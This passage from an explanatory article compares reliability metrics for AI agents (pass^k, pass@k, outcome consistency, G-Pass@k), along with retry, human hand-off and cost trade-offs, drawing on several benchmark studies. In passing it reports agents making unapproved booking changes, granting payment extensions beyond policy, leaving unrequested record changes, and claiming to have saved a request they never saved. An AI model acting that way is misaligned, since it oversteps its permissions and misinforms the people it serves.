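Each term is the share of groups with exactly j successes. When m equals k, only the last term remains and the formula gives pass^k. When m is 1, it gives pass@k. The table below compares these measures on five invented agents with k = 8, using their true success rates and requiring at least six successes for G-Pass@8.

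| Agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency | pass@8 − pass^8 | pass^8 / pass^1 | G-Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 points | No value | 0% |
| 10% on every task | 10% | 0.0% | 0.64 | 57 points | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 99 points | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43.0% | 0.64 | 57 points | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 points | 100% | 50% |

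G-Pass@8 allows occasional failures, so when it requires six successes in eight runs, the agent with a 90% success rate scores 96.2%. That suits a user who can tolerate a few errors, but the score doesn't show that this agent fails at least once in eight runs on more than half of the tasks. The score also depends on the chosen threshold, and requiring seven successes would lower it to 81%.

When G-Pass@k requires at least 75% of runs to succeed, its score approaches the share of tasks with a θ above 75% as k grows (if no task has a θ of exactly 75%), whereas pass^k keeps falling for any agent with a θ below 100%. G-Pass@k is therefore better for counting the tasks that meet a stated success rate. But it doesn't separate accuracy from consistency either, because an agent that always fails is consistent but scores zero on both metrics.

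### The same result from different actions

All of these measures compare grades, but two runs can get the same grade after doing different things, and sometimes the difference matters. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders, sometimes charging the customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. Both runs may end well, but if a run is interrupted between the two steps, the customer will have been charged only if the agent charges first.

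Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined 1,140 runs of six models on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and emailing her about a change to a meeting. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. The order of the tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details in the calls, such as search terms and message texts, had a similarity of only 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because when two runs call different tools at the same step, the details usually count as different too.

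The half of model and task combinations with more stable tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the less stable half. Variation in the details was not significantly related to success. Yagubyan concludes that this variation is harmless and recommends using the similarity of tool sequences as a sign of reliability that doesn't require a grader.

The grading makes both results less surprising. A run failed if the agent left out a required tool, which also made its sequence less similar to the others. By contrast, the grader checked only some of the details. For the message about the meeting, it looked for the recipient's address and the text "3pm", so other changes in wording could not affect the result. Easier tasks may also give the agent fewer ways to vary. The study therefore shows a useful correlation, but not that making an agent follow the same steps would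 make it succeed.

In medicine, the details can matter more. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that order tests, medication and referrals through a copy of a hospital record system. They ran two small open models on 50 tasks at two temperatures, five times per task in each condition, for 1,000 runs, and compared the orders the agents placed.

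Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7 varied the most. In 43 tasks it issued an order in at least one run, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28 the differences were clinically meaningful, such as a change in the test requested, the value recorded or the dose. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks all five runs were scored the same, as failures, so outcome consistency would give each of those tasks a perfect score.

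This is a more serious problem for outcome consistency than for pass^k. Across both models and temperatures, Bellibatlu and colleagues found 38 groups of five runs in which the orders changed but the verdict didn't. In 36 of them, every run failed, so they add nothing to pass^k. In the other two, every run passed and the orders differed only in how they labelled the same procedure, so the study contains no case in which an agent passed all five runs while changing what it ordered for the patient.

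That result offers only limited reassurance about pass^k. The models passed between 18% and 31% of runs, so they had few chances to succeed in different ways. The result also depends on the grader checking the right things. On τ-bench, for example, an agent that skips a required confirmation on some runs can still have a perfect pass^k.

### Why a user might want them combined

A customer who relies on an agent needs it to succeed repeatedly. From that point of view, an agent that always fails should score zero, because its consistency is useless to them. If a change made a task with a 50% success rate fail every time, outcome consistency would rise, but pass^k would fall slightly, which better reflects the customer's loss.

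The strongest case for measuring consistency separately is that it would help people who build and supervise agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because developers can find and fix its failures or send those tasks to a person. Pass^8 also scores the first agent higher, but a supervisor can't learn much from it about the failures. A task with a θ of zero and a task with a θ of 50% add almost the same amount to pass^8, although only the first fails predictably enough to hand to a person in advance.

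Consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming, where an agent that returned the same ideas every time would do its job badly. Pass^k could still be useful there if the grader accepted any good set of ideas, because runs can all succeed without producing the same output.

Pass^k is thus a measure of repeated success. It works as a measure of consistency only between agents with similar values of pass^1, where accuracy can't explain the difference. The choice between the measures depends on the question:

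| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the agent succeed? | pass^1 |
| How often would it succeed in all k runs of a task? | pass^k |
| How much do grades vary between runs, whether the agent usually succeeds or fails? | Outcome consistency, or pass@k − pass^k |
| After one success on a task, how likely are k − 1 more? | pass^k / pass^1 |
| How often would it succeed in at least a chosen share of k runs? | G-Pass@k |
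| Does it do the same things each time? | A comparison of its tool calls or orders |

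## What pass^k says about an agent in use

A pass^8 of 25% means a one-in-four chance that an agent will serve eight customers in a row well when all eight bring the same problem, though people often leave out that condition. If each customer brings a problem drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance is (pass^1)^8, which is never higher than pass^8 and can be far lower. On τ-bench's retail tasks, gpt-4o had a pass^8 just under 25%, but it would serve eight customers with randomly drawn problems without a failure only about 2% of the time.

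### One problem or eight

Some descriptions of pass^k misstate or blur what it measures, which is how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reported gpt-4o's pass^8 as a 25% chance of resolving a customer's problem, but the chance for a single customer was 61.2%. A newsletter from the company TinyFish calculates that an agent with a 90% success rate gets through eight consecutive tasks 43% of the time, then offers pass^k as the measure for this kind of work. The 43% is right for eight assorted tasks, but an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. The software vendor Future AGI explains pass^k with an agent that makes one attempt with each of ten customers, but doesn't say whether they all have the same problem.

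Sometimes many customers do bring the same problem. When a storm cancels a flight, for example, hundreds of passengers may ask the airline's agent for the same rebooking. But the airline would then want the agent's success rate for rebooking, and pass^k is an average over every problem in the benchmark. On an ordinary day, customers bring a mixture of problems, and gpt-4o's 2% is the better guide.

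Customers with the same problem also differ in personality. In a small experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an agent's success rate on one task was 50% with some simulated personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 runs across five tasks and four personalities, about one per combination, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the gap were real and half of all customers belonged to each group, pass^8 would depend, as with reworded requests, on whether the groups counted as one task or two. It would be 10% if each run used a random personality, and would average 50% if each group were a separate task.

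It is also unclear how well an agent's pass^k on a benchmark predicts repeated success with real customers. Neither Yao and colleagues nor *One Success Isn't Reliability* compared benchmark scores with an agent's record in deployment. Seshadri and colleagues' test with real people measured only single-run success. A direct test would need a company's conversation logs, grouped by problem, with a reliable judgment of whether the agent succeeded in each conversation.

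### 40,000 failures either way

If customers bring the benchmark's tasks in equal proportions, the expected number of failures depends only on pass^1. An agent with a pass^1 of 60% will fail about 40,000 of 100,000 conversations, however quickly its pass^k falls as k grows. If the tasks it tends to fail are rare in real traffic, it will fail less often than its pass^1 suggests.

The decay curve doesn't affect how much the total number of failures varies if each customer's problem is an independent random draw. Every agent with a 60% average success rate then has the same standard deviation, about 155 failures in 100,000 conversations. The variation differs between these agents only when problems arrive in clusters. When a storm forces many passengers to rebook, an agent that always fails at rebooking will fail all of them, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task will fail about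 two in five.

An agent with a higher pass^k can still fail more often. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.4 on pass^20 in Thinkingbox-bench, but over 100,000 requests like those in the benchmark, Astra would fail about 41,700 times and GPT-5.4 about 34,600 times.

Pass^k adds a clue to where the failures are, which matters when a company deals with them by sending some tasks to a person or letting the agent try again. The table below applies both remedies to the three invented agents that average 60%: the even agent (60% on every task), the mixed agent (90% on half of the tasks, 30% on the rest) and the all-or-nothing agent (100% on three-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest).

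| Per 100,000 tasks | Even agent | Mixed agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 21.5% | 60% |
| Failures with one attempt at each task | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Failures if a person takes the hardest half of the tasks | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Failures with up to three attempts and a perfect check | 6,400 | 17,200 | 40,000 |

With a person taking the hardest tasks, the all-or-nothing agent is the best of the three. With retries, it is the worst.

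### Sending tasks to a person

Handing over the hardest tasks works only if the company can recognise them before the agent starts. A benchmark runs the same task repeatedly, which shows how often the agent fails it. A new request has no such record, so the company needs some feature of the request that predicts failure.

The type of business is one such feature. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs at the online shop but only 50% at the hotel group, where GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68%. Kimi-K3 did best at the shop, with 82%. If a dispatcher sent each of the benchmark's five kinds of work to the model that did best on it, the average would be 70.5%, four points above Opus 5, the best single model. That average is slightly too high, because the models were chosen and scored on the same runs.

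This gain comes from breaking down the single-run success rate by kind of work. A pass^k well above (pass^1)^k means that some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, so the breakdown may be worth doing, although the hard tasks may have nothing recognisable in common.

Some tasks that an agent always fails are broken rather than hard. Anthropic advises developers that a broken task is the most likely cause when a leading model fails every one of many trials. This explanation fits τ-bench's airline domain, where Princeton HAL lists faulty tasks. It fits Thinkingbox-bench less well, because Kimi-K3 solved most of the tasks that Astra always failed there. Developers can't tell from the score whether a task is broken or too hard for the agent, so they should read some of the failed runs before they hire people to take over the work.

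### Trying again

With a perfect check after each attempt, the even agent fails a task only if it fails three times in a row. This happens 6.4% of the time (0.4^3), so its success rate rises from 60% to 93.6%. The all-or-nothing agent doesn't improve, because it fails the same tasks every time. It also uses more attempts, averaging 1.8 per task against 1.56 for the even agent. The even agent is therefore more useful here, despite its much lower pass^8.

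This result holds only if something reliably detects failed attempts and those attempts do no lasting harm. *My pipeline inspector got hands* (Seifert, 2026) describes an agent that handles failed data-loading jobs and comes close to meeting both conditions. If the fault looks temporary, the agent reruns the job once. If the problem is in the code or settings, it edits them, reruns the job, and undoes the change if the new run fails. This check can still miss failures, because a job can finish without an error and load the wrong data.

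Success is harder to check in customer service because, as Future AGI points out, a support agent has no test suite for whether it applied a refund policy correctly. Looking for visible signs of failure would help little, since about two-thirds of the failed runs on Thinkingbox-bench looked finished. If a company retried only the other third, the even agent's success rate within three attempts would be about 69% instead of 93.6%.

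Failed attempts also do damage. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left at least one change in the records that the task didn't call for. If the even agent did so at the same rate, it would leave unwanted changes in about 17,000 of 100,000 runs with one attempt per task. With up to three attempts per task, it would make more failed attempts, and about 27,000 of them would leave unwanted changes unless something undid them.

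A retry after an unwanted change doesn't start from the same state as the first attempt. For example, if an agent wrongly processes Mei Davis's exchange, her order can't be changed again, so a second attempt can't succeed. Each attempt counted in pass@k starts with a fresh database, so pass@k would overstate the benefit of retrying.

Without a check or a way to undo mistakes, each customer gets one attempt, and the even agent loses its advantage because both agents fail 40,000 times. The all-or-nothing agent is the better choice if the company can recognise the tasks that agent fails and avoid giving them to it. Otherwise the two are equally bad, although pass^8 is 1.7% for the even agent and 60% for the all-or-nothing agent.

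### Dice that look good

In January 2026 Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, criticized pass@k in a blog post called *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His main example uses two dice, with success defined as rolling a particular number. A twenty-sided die succeeds 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%, and a six-sided die has a pass@10 of about 84%. Brooker calls the metric "exponentially forgiving" and says that a fairly low k can make anything look good.

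A large k can also make a fairly good agent look hopeless under pass^k. A twenty-sided die that fails on only one number has a pass^100 of 0.6%. This part of the argument is therefore a case against reporting either pass@k or pass^k without a reason for the chosen k.

A die, like the even agent, has the same chance of success each time. Many agents' chances vary, and an agent scores zero on any task it can't do, whatever the value of k.

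Brooker argues more convincingly that someone who has to ask an agent ten times to get one good result thinks the agent is junk. He adds that people often give agents jobs with several steps and are happy only if every step works, and he considers pass^k a much better metric for such jobs. But the steps of a job are usually different tasks. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all work is the product of their separate success rates, which is closer to (pass^1)^k than to pass^k. Pass^k could therefore make the agent look more dependable than it is.

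He does accept pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no humans are involved. The retry example supports the need for a reliable evaluator. Simplicity seems less important, because it makes sense to retry a difficult mathematical proof if a computer can check the result. He doesn't list the condition that failed attempts do no harm, although it rules out many business tasks that would otherwise qualify.

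The entry *pass@k* in an online guide to AI defends the metric as a way to tell a model that can't do a task from one that can't do it consistently. In its example, a model with a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 80% "clearly knows how to solve the task". Brooker's six-sided die is a good counterexample, since it has a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@10 but succeeds only by luck. But luck is a poor explanation when success requires an exact set of changes to a database, so in those tasks the gap between pass@1 and pass@10 is informative. Some tasks in the example must also be much harder for the model than others, because a 30% chance on every task would give a pass@10 of 97%.

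Anthropic advises choosing between pass@k and pass^k by what the product requires, which is more useful than a general verdict on either. It also notes that in coding, developers often care most about the first attempt, which means pass^1. Even a customer-facing agent doesn't always need to succeed on every attempt. A support agent could draft several versions of a refund, have a program check each against the policy, and issue only one that passes. The customer would see a single attempt, so getting at least one draft right would matter more than getting them all right.

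### How large k should be

The usual choice of k = 8 gives very reliable agents similar scores. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task has a 92% chance of eight successes in a row. An agent with a 99.9% success rate fails only a tenth as often, but its chance is 99%. At k = 100, the scores are 37% and 90%. The gap is widest, at about 70 percentage points, when k is around 255.

The useful range of k depends on how often the agent fails. A score of θ^k, where θ is the agent's success rate on a single run, drops to one half at a k of about 7 if θ is 90%, 69 if θ is 99%, and 693 if θ is 99.9%. Scores are all close to 100% when k is far below that number and close to zero when it is far above.

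Large values of k are expensive to measure. At the prices in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 100 runs of all 507 tasks would cost about $4,300 for GPT-5.4 and $16,000 for Claude Opus 5. Eight runs of each task would cost much less and are enough to distinguish an average success rate of 99% from one of 99.9%. In those 4,056 runs, an agent would fail about 41 times at the first rate and about four times at the second. However, these totals can't show which tasks the agent does reliably.

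For a deployed agent, it makes more sense to base k on the job than on convention. If an agent prepares a company's payroll every month, k = 12 is the natural choice because it covers a year of runs. A 95% chance of a year without a mistake requires a success rate of 99.6% per run. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 700 runs without a failure.

### Small mistakes and expensive ones

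Pass^k counts every failure the same, whatever the value of k. Kundu and Milletarì describe an agent that told a hotel guest it had added a request for a quiet room but never saved it. That run scores zero, as does the one with the unapproved change to the $1,450 hotel booking, even though the guest who wanted a quiet room can ask again at the desk.

Some failures in *One Success Isn't Reliability* are milder still. In one, a customer asked about a missing package, and the agent found the right record and reported its status correctly but didn't put the support ticket on hold, as the store's policy required. In another failed run, an agent at the car insurer gave a customer a third payment extension when the limit was two, which could cost the company money.

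An agent with a higher pass^k score can still do more damage, because the score doesn't measure how severe each failure is. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and each failure costs $5, while another succeeds 97% of the time but each failure costs $500. Their pass^8 scores are 43% and 78%. Over 1,000 conversations, the first agent's failures cost $500 and the second's cost $15,000. A company could count expensive failures separately, or set a stricter target for tasks that move money than for tasks that update a ticket.

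### The price of dependable runs

The November revision of *One Success Isn't Reliability* also compares the cost of success across models. The researchers priced each model's recorded token use at the cheapest suitable rate on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, on 20 September 2026. They then divided the cost of all 10,140 runs, including failures, by the number of successful runs and, separately, by the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 runs.

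| Model | Average cost per run | Cost per successful run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Total cost per task solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | $0.08 | $0.127 | 82 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.09 | $0.131 | 128 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | $0.14 | $0.242 | 68 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.17 | $0.291 | 231 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.32 | $0.475 | 241 | $13.30 |

Kundu and Milletarì sum this up by saying that the cheapest successful attempt is not the cheapest dependable task. Their claim holds by a narrow margin. GPT-5.6-sol costs the least per successful run and GPT-5.4 the least per task solved in all 20 runs, but the two are less than half a cent apart per successful run. Astra is a clearer example. It costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 per successful run, but only about 10% more per task solved in all 20 runs.

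Once a company knows that GPT-5.4 can do a task, each run of the task costs about nine cents, not the $6.80 in the last column. That figure also depends on the number of runs. With 40 runs per task, the total cost would double and the number of tasks with a perfect record could not rise. The figure leaves out the cost of the simulated user, the computers that host the test and, most importantly, the agent's mistakes.

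A company that can't tell tasks apart in advance would do better with GPT-5.4 than with Astra, because GPT-5.4 fails less often and costs half as much per run. If the company can instead give a model only the tasks it solved in all 20 runs and send the rest to people, Astra would handle 46% of the work and GPT-5.4 only 25%. At the average cost per run, Astra is then cheaper if a person costs more than about 27 cents per task.
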